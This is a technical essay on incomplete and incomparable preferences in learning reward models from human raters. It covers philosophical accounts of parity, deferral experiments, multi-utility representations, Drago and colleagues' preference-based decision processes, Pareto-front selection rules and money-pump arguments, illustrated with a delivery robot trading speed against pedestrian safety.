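If the rater were indifferent between S and F, the two would be interchangeable in every set, but F makes F-minus unacceptable and S does not. This is the small-improvement test expressed in choices. The answers also violate the standard axiom. S and F-minus are both acceptable in the third row, so under the axiom F-minus should also be acceptable in the fourth, where S is accepted again. An economist who insisted on the axiom would call the rater inconsistent, but a rater whose only rule is to reject any run worse than another on offer would give the same answers.

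The method requires more than a single click on a pair, and it assumes the answers are stable. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends it to choices that vary at random, which are closer to the data raters produce.

### Gap, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers agree that cases like S, F and F-minus exist but disagree about how to explain them. Raz holds that neither run is better, that they are not equally good, and that no further fact would settle the comparison. On his view, either choice is then rationally permissible.

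In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang argues that such options can nonetheless be compared, by a fourth relation that she calls being on a par. In the robot example, S is clearly better than a nine-minute run that passes at 0.3 m, so those two are comparable. Making the nine-minute run one second faster surely cannot make the pair incomparable. But 300 such steps lead to F, so S and F must be comparable too. The small-improvement test shows that neither is better and that they aren't equal, so they must be on a par. The weak point is the chain of small steps, since the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap after someone has removed all but one grain.

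John Broome, in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997), thinks the resemblance to heaps is the whole explanation. On his view, "better than" is vague, and for runs like F it is neither true nor false that S is better. He argues that this excludes real gaps, meaning ranges of runs that are definitely neither better nor worse than S. Suppose there were such a range among the fast runs. Its edges would surely be blurred, so some run at the edge would be definitely not worse than S, while it would be neither true nor false that the run is better. Broome holds that any such run is better than S, so the edge could not be blurred. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject that principle, and much of the debate is now about it.

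In "The Case for Comparability" (2023), Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend the opposite extreme from Raz. They argue that for any comparative in ordinary language, if two things have the quality to some degree, one has it at least as much as the other. Their main evidence is that some inferences seem plainly valid but would fail if things could be incomparable. For example, if S was a good run and F was not, it seems to follow that S was better than F. On this view, premises 1 and 3 of the test go beyond the evidence, because a rater who can't say that S is better than F-minus has not established that it isn't.

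This last point is a good one, and it applies to everything a rater reports. But these philosophers are mostly discussing which option is better, while a reward model is supposed to capture what a rater prefers, and a person may have no preference even where there is a fact about which option is better. (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw consequences for preference as well, since "wants more" is also a comparative.)

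| View | S and F | Would more thought help the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability (Raz) | Neither is better, and they are not equal | No |
| Parity (Chang) | Comparable, but neither better nor equal | It would not produce a winner |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | Only by making "better" more precise |
| Comparability (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl) | One is at least as good, perhaps unknowably | Possibly |

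A tie is the wrong label whichever of these views is right. Even Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's position gives no reason to think that S and F are equal, or that S belongs halfway between F and F-minus, where the Bradley–Terry fit put it. The views differ more over whether to keep asking which run is better. If one run really is better, further questions may eventually reveal which, and a single score is at least the right kind of answer.

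### People who may decline to choose

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, proposed that people who are allowed to put off a decision do so more often when the options conflict. In their best-known example, retold in UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011), people imagined seeing a cheap, popular Sony music player on sale. 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When they could also buy a more expensive and more sophisticated Aiwa player, 27% chose each player and 46% waited.

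If everyone had a score for each player and for waiting, adding the second player could have drawn people away from the Sony or from waiting, but it could not have made more people wait. Tversky and Shafir concluded that conflict itself makes people hesitate. They also found that people hesitated more when neither option dominated the other than when one did.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, explains the hesitation differently. People in his studies put off choosing more often when the options were close in attractiveness. He suggests that they were unsure of their preferences and knew that a small difference might reverse. When they first practised trading the options off against money, the effect of closeness shrank significantly. This looks more like near-ties and tentative preferences than permanent incomparability, because practice would do little for people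 whose values don't rank the options.

In experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues at the University of St Andrews, participants chose among five headsets, presented in all 26 possible sets of two or more. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a better-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to choose every time. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if that set was selected for payment. A quarter of participants received a headset they had chosen, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully.

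About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the sets. The researchers then checked whether each person's remaining choices were consistent with a single ranking.

| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 154 |
| Fully consistent choices, everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Fully consistent choices, most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
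| Fully consistent choices, least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

The last two rows group people by their answers to a personality questionnaire. Forcing a choice made little difference for decisive people and a large difference for indecisive people, as we would expect from Luce and Raiffa's remark.

Some of the overall gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same sets, the figures became 57% and 61%. The 14-point gap was statistically significant only when both experiments were combined (p = 0.018), and a third experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall difference. The evidence that forcing people to choose adds contradictions is therefore only suggestive, and it comes mostly from the indecisive participants.

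The deferrals followed a pattern. One participant chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but deferred whenever v and z were both available. A model in which people choose an option only if it beats all the others, and otherwise defer, fitted 81% of the deferring participants better than a complete ranking did, although it fitted only 30% perfectly. Participants in the first experiment knew they could try the headsets before making a final choice, while those in the second could not try them. Deferral was about equally common in both experiments, which is evidence against missing information as the main cause, though deferring also cost less in the second.

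Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that deferring a choice is not enough to show that a person's preferences are incomplete. In their first experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when only one headset was on offer, so they had nothing to compare it with. The main results hold with or without these people. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which half of the participants repeatedly let a randomising device choose between two gambles for them. About half of these people would never pay to do so, which fits indecision, but about a third always would, which suggests that they liked randomising.

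*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) comes closest to the separation that Eliaz and Ok described. Its 282 participants saw 50 sets of gift cards and could select as many options as they liked from each. Some could also pay a little to defer the choice. A complete ranking, with ties allowed, best described 35% of participants, and incomplete preferences best described 21%. For nearly two thirds of that 21%, the recovered preferences contained both ties and unranked pairs, and the two could be distinguished in the data. None of the paper's models described the remaining 44% well, so these figures don't show how common incomplete preferences are in general.

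These experiments make it hard to claim that people always have a ranking ready, but they are much weaker evidence about raters. The participants chose for themselves from a handful of products, whereas a rater judges unfamiliar behaviour that will affect other people. Shoppers may also defer a choice because they hope for a better offer, and a rater comparing two fixed clips has no such motive. The participants did not compare an agent's trajectories, and nobody trained anything on their answers.

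The difference in pace may matter most. Across five studies, *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* finds that time pressure makes people less likely to defer a choice when the conflict between options is high, but not when it is low. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered within seconds. If the finding carries over, hurried raters will rank many pairs that they would decline to rank on reflection, and the data will not distinguish these answers from ordinary preferences. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) write in *Reason-based choice* that people who have to choose often construct reasons to resolve the conflict. A rater might choose between S and F because one robot moved more smoothly, and the reward model would then learn to value smoothness.

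### What discarding removes

Discarding incomparable pairs was sensible for the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, because their instructions show that raters marked pairs as incomparable when they lacked information. The researchers told raters to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task where the agent balances a pendulum, they warned raters to expect many "can't tells" because the pendulum would be off the screen.

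The instructions also settled most conflicts between goals in advance. For the hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height mattered only if the two robots were roughly tied on distance. For a robot arm reaching for a target, staying at a medium distance throughout was better than being near for part of the time and far for the rest. Raters who followed these rules had few trade-offs left to judge, so discarding pairs probably did little harm.

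The same practice has a different effect when nobody has fixed the priorities. Return to the rater who can't rank S against 0.3 m runs of between three and seven minutes. Suppose the reward model scores each run as

score = k × (closest pass in metres) − (time in minutes)

where k is the number of minutes that one metre of space is worth. Because the rater prefers S to slower runs than these, k must be at least 1.67. Because the rater prefers faster runs to S, k can be at most 5. Any value in between agrees with every preference the rater has expressed. With k = 3, F scores 1.4 points higher than S. With k = 4.5, S scores 0.4 higher than F.

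The program has discarded the pairs the rater declined to rank, which are the ones that could narrow this range. It will still produce a value of k, and if it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, that value depends partly on how often raters made mistakes on the easier pairs. Suppose raters reliably spot a 30-second delay but often misjudge distances on video because the camera angle is poor. The program then gives distance too little weight, and the robot learns to pass closer to people.

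A designer who kept the declined pairs would learn that the rater accepts the whole range of values for k, and where that range lies, but still would not get a single value. Drago and colleagues point out that an inability to decide is informative because it locates the conflict between objectives. Once the pairs are discarded, the designer can't tell from the data whether the rater considered a conflict and could not resolve it, or was never asked to make the comparison.

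Discarding the pairs that raters decline to rank can lose a lot of information. If two criteria vary independently, each run will be better on one of them in half of randomly chosen pairs. With five such criteria, about 94% of pairs contain some conflict. Raters will have firm views about many of these pairs, but the ones they decline to rank will come disproportionately from this group. The problem probably grows during training. An untrained robot is often both slow and dangerous, so early comparisons are easy. As it stops making plain mistakes, more of the remaining differences between its runs are trade-offs, and the program discards more of the answers about the choices it still has to make.

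There is still a reasonable case for discarding "cannot compare" answers, because a program that learns from them may mistake a rater's confusion for a conflict of values. Separate buttons for "I can't see or follow what happened" and "each is better in a way I can't weigh" would help. The designer could then apply the small-improvement test to a sample of the pairs marked with the second button, by asking the same rater to compare S with F-minus and with the five-minute run. This would add just two questions per sampled pair, but only an experiment on agent behaviour could show whether hurried raters would use the buttons as intended.

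## Representing a partial order with several utility functions

The rater in the last section accepted every exchange rate from about 1.67 to 5 minutes of delivery time per metre of space. A designer who wants a single score has to pick one of these rates. With two scores, the designer can keep both ends of the range:

u₁ = (5/3) × (closest pass in metres) − (time in minutes)

u₂ = 5 × (closest pass in metres) − (time in minutes)

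| Run | Time | Closest pass | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 minutes | 0.3 m | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| F-minus | 4.5 minutes | 0.3 m | −4 | −3 |
| S | 9 minutes | 1.5 m | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| Slow and close | 8 minutes | 0.3 m | −7.5 | −6.5 |

One run is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every utility. F scores higher than F-minus on both. S scores lower than F and F-minus on u₁ but higher on u₂, so it is incomparable with each of them. S scores higher than the slow, close run on both utilities, which agrees with the rater's preference for S over any 0.3 m run longer than seven minutes. Two runs with identical scores on both utilities are equally good, so ties can now be distinguished from incomparable pairs.

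Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that preferences without completeness might lead to a vector of utilities, but did not work out the idea. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave conditions under which preferences that are not too incomplete have such a vector, with continuous utilities. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that surprisingly weak conditions are enough unless the number of utilities has to be finite. For a finite number of runs, a finite number of utilities is always enough.

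### Adding chance

This representation is purely ordinal. Only the order of the runs on each utility matters, so we could replace the u₁ column with the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 and still describe the same preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, apply the same idea to lotteries. For a set U of utilities, a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when

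E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

They prove that transitive preferences over lotteries have such a representation if and only if they satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. (The proof needs a technical condition on the set of outcomes, which any finite set of runs meets.)

In this version, the differences between a utility's values matter as well as their order. A designer can add a constant to a utility, multiply it by a positive number, or add a weighted sum of existing utilities to the list without changing the preferences. For example, the score with a rate of 3 minutes per metre equals 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, so including it makes no difference. But replacing u₁'s values with their ranks could change which lotteries are better. As with a single utility, the designer can measure the values only by asking the rater about lotteries.

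Dubra and colleagues prove that their axioms always allow a single utility of the kind Aumann described, which respects every strict preference. The 3-minute score is an example. But an individual utility in U can give two options equal scores even when the rater strictly prefers one. S and a seven-minute run at 0.3 m both score −6.5 on u₁, although S scores higher on the rater's other utility. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that the 2004 theorem typically produces some utilities with such ties, and identifies the preferences for which a designer can avoid them.

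### A decision process with unranked trajectories

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, apply the ordinal version to reinforcement learning. Their preference-based Markov decision process resembles Wirth and colleagues' definition, but it replaces the discount factor with a fixed number of steps, H, and the answer probabilities with a preorder over complete trajectories. The preorder is known and free of errors, but it may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. The policy can use the whole history to choose an action.

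A list of m utilities is compatible with the preorder if it follows Ok's rule that one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on all m utilities. Each list determines a single preorder, with which infinitely many other lists are also compatible.

### How many utilities are enough

Sorting the runs by one utility and breaking any ties in a way that respects the rater's preferences gives a linear extension, a total order that contradicts none of those preferences. Several linear extensions together represent the preorder if the rankings they all agree on are exactly the rater's. In a 1941 paper, Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller called the smallest number of linear extensions needed the order dimension.

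Drago and colleagues prove that the order dimension is also the smallest possible number of utilities. If a set of total orders represents the preorder, numbering the runs by their position in each order gives one utility per order. Conversely, each utility gives a total order, so there can't be fewer utilities than the order dimension. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, proves a similar equivalence for countable sets of outcomes.

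A complete ranking has dimension one, and F, F-minus and S have dimension two. For an order that needs three utilities, suppose a rater marks each of six runs as good or bad on speed, distance and smoothness. Three of the runs are each good on only one of these criteria, and the other three are each bad on only one. The rater prefers one run to another only if it is good on every criterion the other is good on and on at least one more.

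The rater can't rank the run that is good only at speed against the run that is bad only at speed. Some utility must therefore put the first above the second, and some utility must do the same for the two distance runs. If a single utility did both, it would have to rank the runs in a circle:

good only at speed > bad only at speed > good only at distance > bad only at distance > good only at speed

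The second and fourth steps are preferences that every utility must respect. Smoothness works in the same way, so the order needs three utilities. Candeal analyses a six-outcome order with this structure and an infinite version that no finite list of utilities can represent.

Finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of trajectories, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof relies on known results about order dimension, which a workshop version of the paper, *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, states most precisely. For any fixed k of 3 or more, it is NP-hard to decide whether an order has dimension at most k. A method that always finds the shortest list would answer this question, because we could count the utilities in the list. The shortest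 list is also hard to approximate, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a list much closer to the shortest than one with a separate utility for every trajectory.

### A faster method that may use too many

Drago and colleagues therefore propose a polynomial-time heuristic that finds a valid list, but not always the shortest one. It uses chains, which are sets of runs that the rater can rank completely. The heuristic first covers all the runs with as few chains as possible. For each chain, it then builds a total order that respects the rater's preferences and places each member of the chain above every run incomparable with that member. Finally, it numbers the runs in each total order from worst to best.

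Suppose we add a medium run M (6 minutes, 0.8 m) to F, F-minus and S, and the rater's only preference is for F over F-minus. The smallest cover has three chains.

| Chain | Total order, worst to best |
|---|---|
| F-minus, F | S, M, F-minus, F |
| M | F-minus, F, S, M |
| S | F-minus, F, M, S |

F therefore gets the utilities (4, 2, 2), F-minus (3, 1, 1), M (2, 4, 3) and S (1, 3, 4). F scores higher than F-minus on all three utilities, while in every other pair each run scores higher on at least one. The method works because two incomparable runs are never in the same chain. Each run ranks above the other in the order built from its own chain, so the two orders rank the pair in opposite ways.

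The second order is unnecessary here because the first and third already rank every pair except F and F-minus in opposite ways. The seven-trajectory example that Drago and colleagues use to illustrate the heuristic also includes an unnecessary order, since the first two of its three orders are enough.

The waste can be much larger. The number of chains equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable runs. Suppose each of 1,000 runs is a little slower than the last but leaves pedestrians a little more space, and a rater can't rank any two of them. The heuristic then returns 1,000 utilities, although two would be enough, one for speed and one for distance from pedestrians. The extra utilities matter because each becomes a separate objective for the agent. The utilities are also unlabeled, so the designer can't assume that any of them measures speed or safety.

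### Comparing policies without choosing utilities

Even the shortest list doesn't settle which policy is better when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose policy A always produces F-minus. Policy B tosses a coin and produces either F or run G, which takes 5 minutes and also passes at 0.3 m. The rater prefers F to F-minus and F-minus to G, but can't rank S against any of them. Both of these lists are compatible with those preferences:

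| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| F | (4, 3) | (5, 4) |
| F-minus | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| G | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Policy A, average | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Policy B, average | (2.5, 1.5) | (3, 2) |

Policy A is better on both utilities in the first list, but policy B is better on both in the second. The designer needs to know whether a reliable 4.5 minutes is better than a gamble between 4 and 5, and cannot find this out by comparing finished runs.

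Drago and colleagues give a similar example with a single utility. They solve the problem by defining dominance so that one policy dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every utility in every compatible list. By this definition, neither A nor B dominates the other. As in Fürnkranz and colleagues' framework, a policy is optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it.

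If the rater can rank every trajectory, this definition reduces to the stochastic dominance described earlier. A program can then check for dominance in one pass through the sorted trajectories, by confirming for every n that the first policy is at least as likely as the second to produce one of the n best.

For a partial order, the same check must succeed in every linear extension. Ten mutually incomparable runs have about 3.6 million linear extensions. Drago and colleagues found no polynomial-time method and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

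The conjecture overstates the difficulty if we measure difficulty by the number of trajectories. Take the top n trajectories of any linear extension. For each trajectory in this group, the group also contains every trajectory the rater prefers to it. Conversely, every group with this property is the top of some linear extension. The first policy therefore dominates the second exactly when it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory in each such group, which is the stricter version of Massey's test from the earlier section on policies.

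The program can also avoid listing the groups, because the condition holds exactly when we can turn the second policy's probabilities into the first's by moving probability only from a run to a better one. This is a transportation problem, which standard network-flow algorithms solve in polynomial time. For instance, a coin toss between F and S dominates a coin toss between F-minus and S, because we can move the half on F-minus to F. The first coin toss neither dominates nor is dominated by a policy that always produces S, because probability can't move between S and F in either direction.

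A bigger concern is that one policy will rarely dominate another. Suppose a policy produces G once in a million runs and F the rest of the time. It doesn't dominate a policy that always produces F-minus, because some compatible utility makes G bad enough to outweigh the gain from getting F instead of F-minus on all the other runs. Drago and colleagues suggest that future work could consider only some of the compatible utilities, but the designer would then need a reason for excluding the others.

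### From utilities to step rewards

Standard algorithms need a reward for each step, so Drago and colleagues also look for step rewards whose return approximates a compatible utility. For a total order, they set the best trajectory's utility to 1 and the worst's to 0, and require the utilities of neighbouring trajectories to differ by at least ε. They then find the utilities and rewards together by solving a quadratic program, which standard software can do. The program minimises η, the sum over all trajectories of the squared difference between utility and return. If η is 0, the rewards reproduce the order exactly. For a partial order, they start from a set of linear extensions and fit one utility and one reward function to each.

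The two-block street from the section on reward functions, where the rater wants the robot to stay on one side, is a useful test. Suppose the rater's full ranking is left-left, right-right, left-right, right-left, and ε is 0.1. No step rewards can reproduce this ranking, and the smallest possible η is 0.3025. Several solutions achieve it, including these two:

| Route | Utility, solution 1 | Return, solution 1 | Utility, solution 2 | Return, solution 2 |
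|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-left | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Right-right | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Left-right | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Right-left | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

An agent trained on the rewards from solution 1 goes left-left, the rater's favourite. With solution 2 it goes left-right, which the rater finds unacceptable, and loses 0.5 in utility. Both solutions have the same objective value in the quadratic program.

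To measure this loss, Drago and colleagues take each undominated policy under the utilities and find the undominated policy under the rewards that falls least short of it, adding up the shortfalls over all m utilities. They do the same in the other direction and take the worst case. They prove that the loss is at most 2√(mη). In the two-block example, this limit is 2√0.3025 = 1.1, which is no help because the utilities run from 0 to 1 and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

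The limit is loose because η adds up errors over all trajectories. A million trajectories with an error of 0.01 each give η = 100 and a limit of 20. An intermediate step in the proof gives a much tighter limit, which is twice the largest error on any single trajectory, added over the utilities. For the two-block street, this limit is 2 × 0.275 = 0.55, close to the actual loss of 0.5.

### Too many trajectories to list

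A problem with S states, A actions and H steps can have up to (SA)^H trajectories, which is about 10²⁶ for 100 states, four actions and ten steps. The heuristic, the dominance check and the quadratic program all work through a list of trajectories, so none is practical for a problem of this size, even when its running time is polynomial in the length of the list. Drago and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows the preorder, and leave learning it from a rater's answers to future work. Their paper contains no experiments. Its main contribution is a precise account of what an agent should aim for when some trajectories are incomparable.

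In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) avoid the exponential growth by assuming that a trajectory's utility is the sum of hidden step rewards. They argue that without this assumption, an algorithm would have to show the rater every trajectory at least once. They look for a reward that predicts the rater's answers for every pair of trajectories, including those a good policy would never produce. Such a reward should be more useful in a new environment than one that is accurate only along the best trajectory.

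This version makes the 2025 framework's computations manageable, but it does not allow incomparable pairs, the feature that distinguished the framework. Each trajectory has a single score, the rater must pick one of the two trajectories, and the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1.

Drago and colleagues show that the stronger assumption still requires many comparisons, even if the rater never errs. A program that chooses all its questions in advance may need at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them, or 798,000 in the problem above. If it can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, the minimum grows as HSA log₂(SA), as in sorting a list, which gives about 35,000, ignoring constants. In the worst case, omitting one necessary comparison can produce an error as large as the maximum possible reward. The program must also be able to construct any trajectory it chooses to show the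 rater, which may not be possible on a real street.

If the rater errs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the program needs repeated answers to estimate how often each option wins. It converts these frequencies into differences in reward, which works best for even splits, as explained in the section on ties. Drago and colleagues' algorithm therefore looks for a set of comparisons that links all the options through pairs as close to 50/50 as possible, and drops the lopsided pairs. They consider this reliance on mild preferences a possible drawback of the Bradley–Terry model.

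If a rater finds some outcomes incomparable, the algorithm can erase a clear preference. Suppose F, S and F-minus are the options in a one-step problem, and the rater answers as before, splitting evenly between F and S and between S and F-minus but choosing F over F-minus 95% of the time. The two even splits link all three options, so the algorithm keeps those comparisons and drops the third. It then assigns equal rewards to all three options, including F and F-minus.

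## Choosing among policies when none is best

Even a designer who knows all of the rater's utilities may finish training with several undominated policies and only one robot to deploy. The rater's preferences rule out every policy that another one beats, but they don't determine which of the remaining policies to install.

### Best and unbeaten options

Amartya Sen described this predicament in general terms. As Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observes, people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. He therefore separated two standards that are easy to confuse. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option on offer. It is maximal if no other option on offer is strictly better. For a set of options O, Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the maximal ones as

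M(O, ≻) = {x ∈ O : there is no y ∈ O with y ≻ x}

If the options are runs F, F-minus and S, none is best, because the rater cannot rank S against either of the others. F and S are both maximal, meaning that the rater prefers no other option to them. F-minus is not maximal, because the rater prefers F to it. A finite set of options always has a maximal one if strict preferences never form a cycle. The Pareto front is the set of maximal policies.

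### What a weighted sum can miss

The usual way to pick one policy from the front is to maximize a weighted sum of the objectives. A small problem from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) shows what this can miss. It has two objectives, called speed and safety here, and two states with two actions each, so the agent has four deterministic policies. The table gives their expected returns from the first state, calculated from the rewards in the paper.

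| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weights on speed that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 8.5 | Below 1/6 |
| P2 | 6.5 | 8 | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| P3 | 10 | 2.5 | None |
| P4 | 12.5 | 2 | Above 1/2 |

None of the four policies beats another on both objectives, but no choice of weights gives P3 the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, for example, P2 and P4 both score 7.25 and P3 scores 6.25.

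Missing P3 matters only if the agent cannot randomise. An agent that follows P2 on a third of its runs and P4 on the rest averages 10.5 for speed and 4 for safety. This beats P3 on both, so P3 is no longer on the front once randomising is allowed.

Lu and colleagues prove that this holds generally for problems with finitely many states and actions. Every policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is on the front, and every policy on the front maximizes some weighted sum, although one of the weights may be zero. A policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its returns are also the average. The achievable returns therefore form a convex shape, which is why weighted sums can reach every policy on the front.

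They say this corrects a long-standing belief that the shape is irregular, which they trace to surveys by Roijers and colleagues (2013) and Hayes and colleagues (2022), among others. Drago and colleagues cite the 2013 survey for the compatible claim that weighted sums recover the whole front when it is convex. The two readings differ on the shape of the front, not on what weighted sums can do.

The proof assumes that each objective is a sum of step rewards. In the two-block street example, the rater wants the robot to stay on one side. A policy that tosses one coin to choose between left-left and right-right always takes an acceptable route. A policy that tosses a new coin in each block takes each action as often as the first policy does, so it earns the same average sum of step rewards, but half of its runs switch sides. If the utility depends on the whole run, the robot has to toss the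 coin once and remember the result.

In practice, weighted sums also miss policies that they could find in theory. Most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, while almost all of the front consists of randomised ones. Suppose the designer wants a randomised policy with returns of 9.5 and 5, halfway between those of P2 and P4. This policy is optimal only at a weight of exactly 0.5, where it ties with P2, P4 and everything between them. The algorithm produces P2 at a weight of 0.49 and P4 at 0.51. Lu and colleagues fix this by giving policies an extra reward for randomising, which removes the ties and lets the solution change gradually with the weights.

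*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which covers the whole front even without randomised policies. It takes the best achievable value of each objective, here 12.5 and 8.5, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from those values. With weights of 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on safety, P3's largest weighted shortfall is 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, compared with about 4.7, 3.3 and 2.9 for P1, P2 and P4. The formula therefore selects P3, which no weighted sum can select.

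Finding the whole front also requires the right utilities. In their 2026 paper on multi-objective problems, Drago and colleagues estimate the utilities from raters who may answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "cannot compare". Under certain conditions, they guarantee that the policies found with weighted sums are undominated or nearly so, but these policies may not cover the whole front.

### Other rules for picking

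Here is what several rules choose in the same problem if the agent may randomise.

| Rule | Speed | Safety | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.4 on speed | 6.5 | 8 | An exchange rate |
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on speed | 12.5 | 2 | An exchange rate |
| Highest return on the worst objective | 7.25 | 7.25 | A common scale |
| Fastest policy with average safety of at least 5 | 9.5 | 5 | A threshold |
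| Arbitrary pick | Any point on the front | Any point on the front | Nothing |

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses weights to solve the worst-objective rule, although the rule doesn't appear to involve any. Each weighting has a highest achievable weighted sum. In the example, this maximum is 8.5 when only safety counts, falls to 7.25 at equal weights, and rises to 12.5 when only speed counts. The lowest maximum, 7.25, is also the highest return the agent can guarantee on both objectives. The agent achieves it by following P2 on seven runs in eight and P4 on the other.

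The worst-objective rule makes sense only if the objectives share a scale. The objectives in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) do, because each is the agent's return under a different possible model of its environment. Utilities inferred from comparisons have no common scale. Adding 10 to every safety score changes none of the rater's preferences, but the rule would then follow P4 on 23 runs in 24.

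A threshold is easier to explain to a city council than a weight, but it also sets an exchange rate between safety and speed. Raising the safety threshold from 5 to 6 reduces speed by one unit, while raising it from 8 to 8.5 reduces speed by two and a half. A designer who chooses the threshold before seeing the front doesn't know which of these trade-offs they are making. The threshold in the table also applies only to average safety, and the agent meets it while following P4, which has a safety score of 2, on half of its runs.

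### An arbitrary pick is not a coin toss

If nothing favours one undominated policy over another, the designer can simply pick one. It is tempting to treat this as equivalent to letting the robot decide at random, but the two can have very different results. Suppose three policies have these expected scores:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 |
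| Coin toss between fast and careful before each run | 5 | 5 |

None of the first three policies beats another, so the designer may install any of them. The coin toss is worse than the balanced policy on both objectives, and it scores 5 to the balanced policy's 7 under any weights the rater would accept.

An arbitrary pick therefore has to last. A robot that chooses afresh each morning between two policies, with no reason to favour either, may end up playing the mixture. A designer who tosses a coin once and installs the winner for good is in a stranger position. Before the toss, this plan has expected scores of 5 and 5, so installing the balanced policy would be better. After the toss, the robot has a policy that nothing beats, and its scores give no reason to replace it. (A von Neumann winner randomises on purpose, but it is judged by how often it wins, not by its average scores.)

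The case against the coin toss depends on comparing averages. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that averages ignore preferences about how returns are distributed, which matter in tasks such as autonomous driving. They extend Pareto optimality to distributions of returns. If the balanced policy scores exactly 7 and 7 on every run, it does not stochastically dominate the coin toss, because the coin toss scores 10 for speed half the time. But if the scores are utilities measured from the rater's choices among lotteries, they already include the rater's attitude to risk, so the balanced policy is better.

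### The exploitation argument

An agent that may pick any maximal option faces another danger when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose the robot starts at the depot. It can take the high street, producing run F, or drive on to a junction. There it can take the quiet route, producing S, or turn back to the high street, producing F-minus.

The robot cannot rank S against F, so driving on to the junction seems acceptable. At the junction it cannot rank F-minus against S, so turning back seems acceptable too. It ends up with F-minus, although it could have had F, which it prefers. In the usual version, a trader offers S for F, then F-minus for S, and keeps the difference between F and F-minus. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some conclude from it that rational preferences must be complete.

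Gustafsson (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022) defends that conclusion but thinks this version is too weak to establish it. The robot doesn't have to turn back at the junction, and a trader might merely swap S for F. He also argues that a careful agent at the depot would take F at once, because driving on can lead to something worse than F but to nothing better.

In his stronger version, this caution harms the agent. The example adds the five-minute run, which is F-minus slowed by half a minute, and S-minus, which is S slowed by half a minute. The robot cannot rank any of the fast runs against either of the safe ones. At each point, it can stop with the run shown or go on.

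| Choice point | Stop with | Or go on to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-minus | Point 2 |
| 2 | The five-minute run | Point 3 |
| 3 | S | Point 4 |
| 4 | F or S-minus | – |

The robot reasons backwards from the end. At point 4 it might choose either run. At point 3, going on risks S-minus, which is worse than S, and offers nothing better than S, so the robot would stop with S. At point 2 it might therefore choose either the five-minute run or S. At point 1, going on risks the five-minute run, which is worse than F-minus, and offers nothing better than F-minus, so the robot stops immediately with F-minus. This is a mistake, this time forced by the robot's own caution, because it could have had F by going on three times.

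### Refusing anything worse than a rejected option

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences and also follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. At the junction, the robot has already turned down F, and F-minus is worse than F, so it takes the quiet route.

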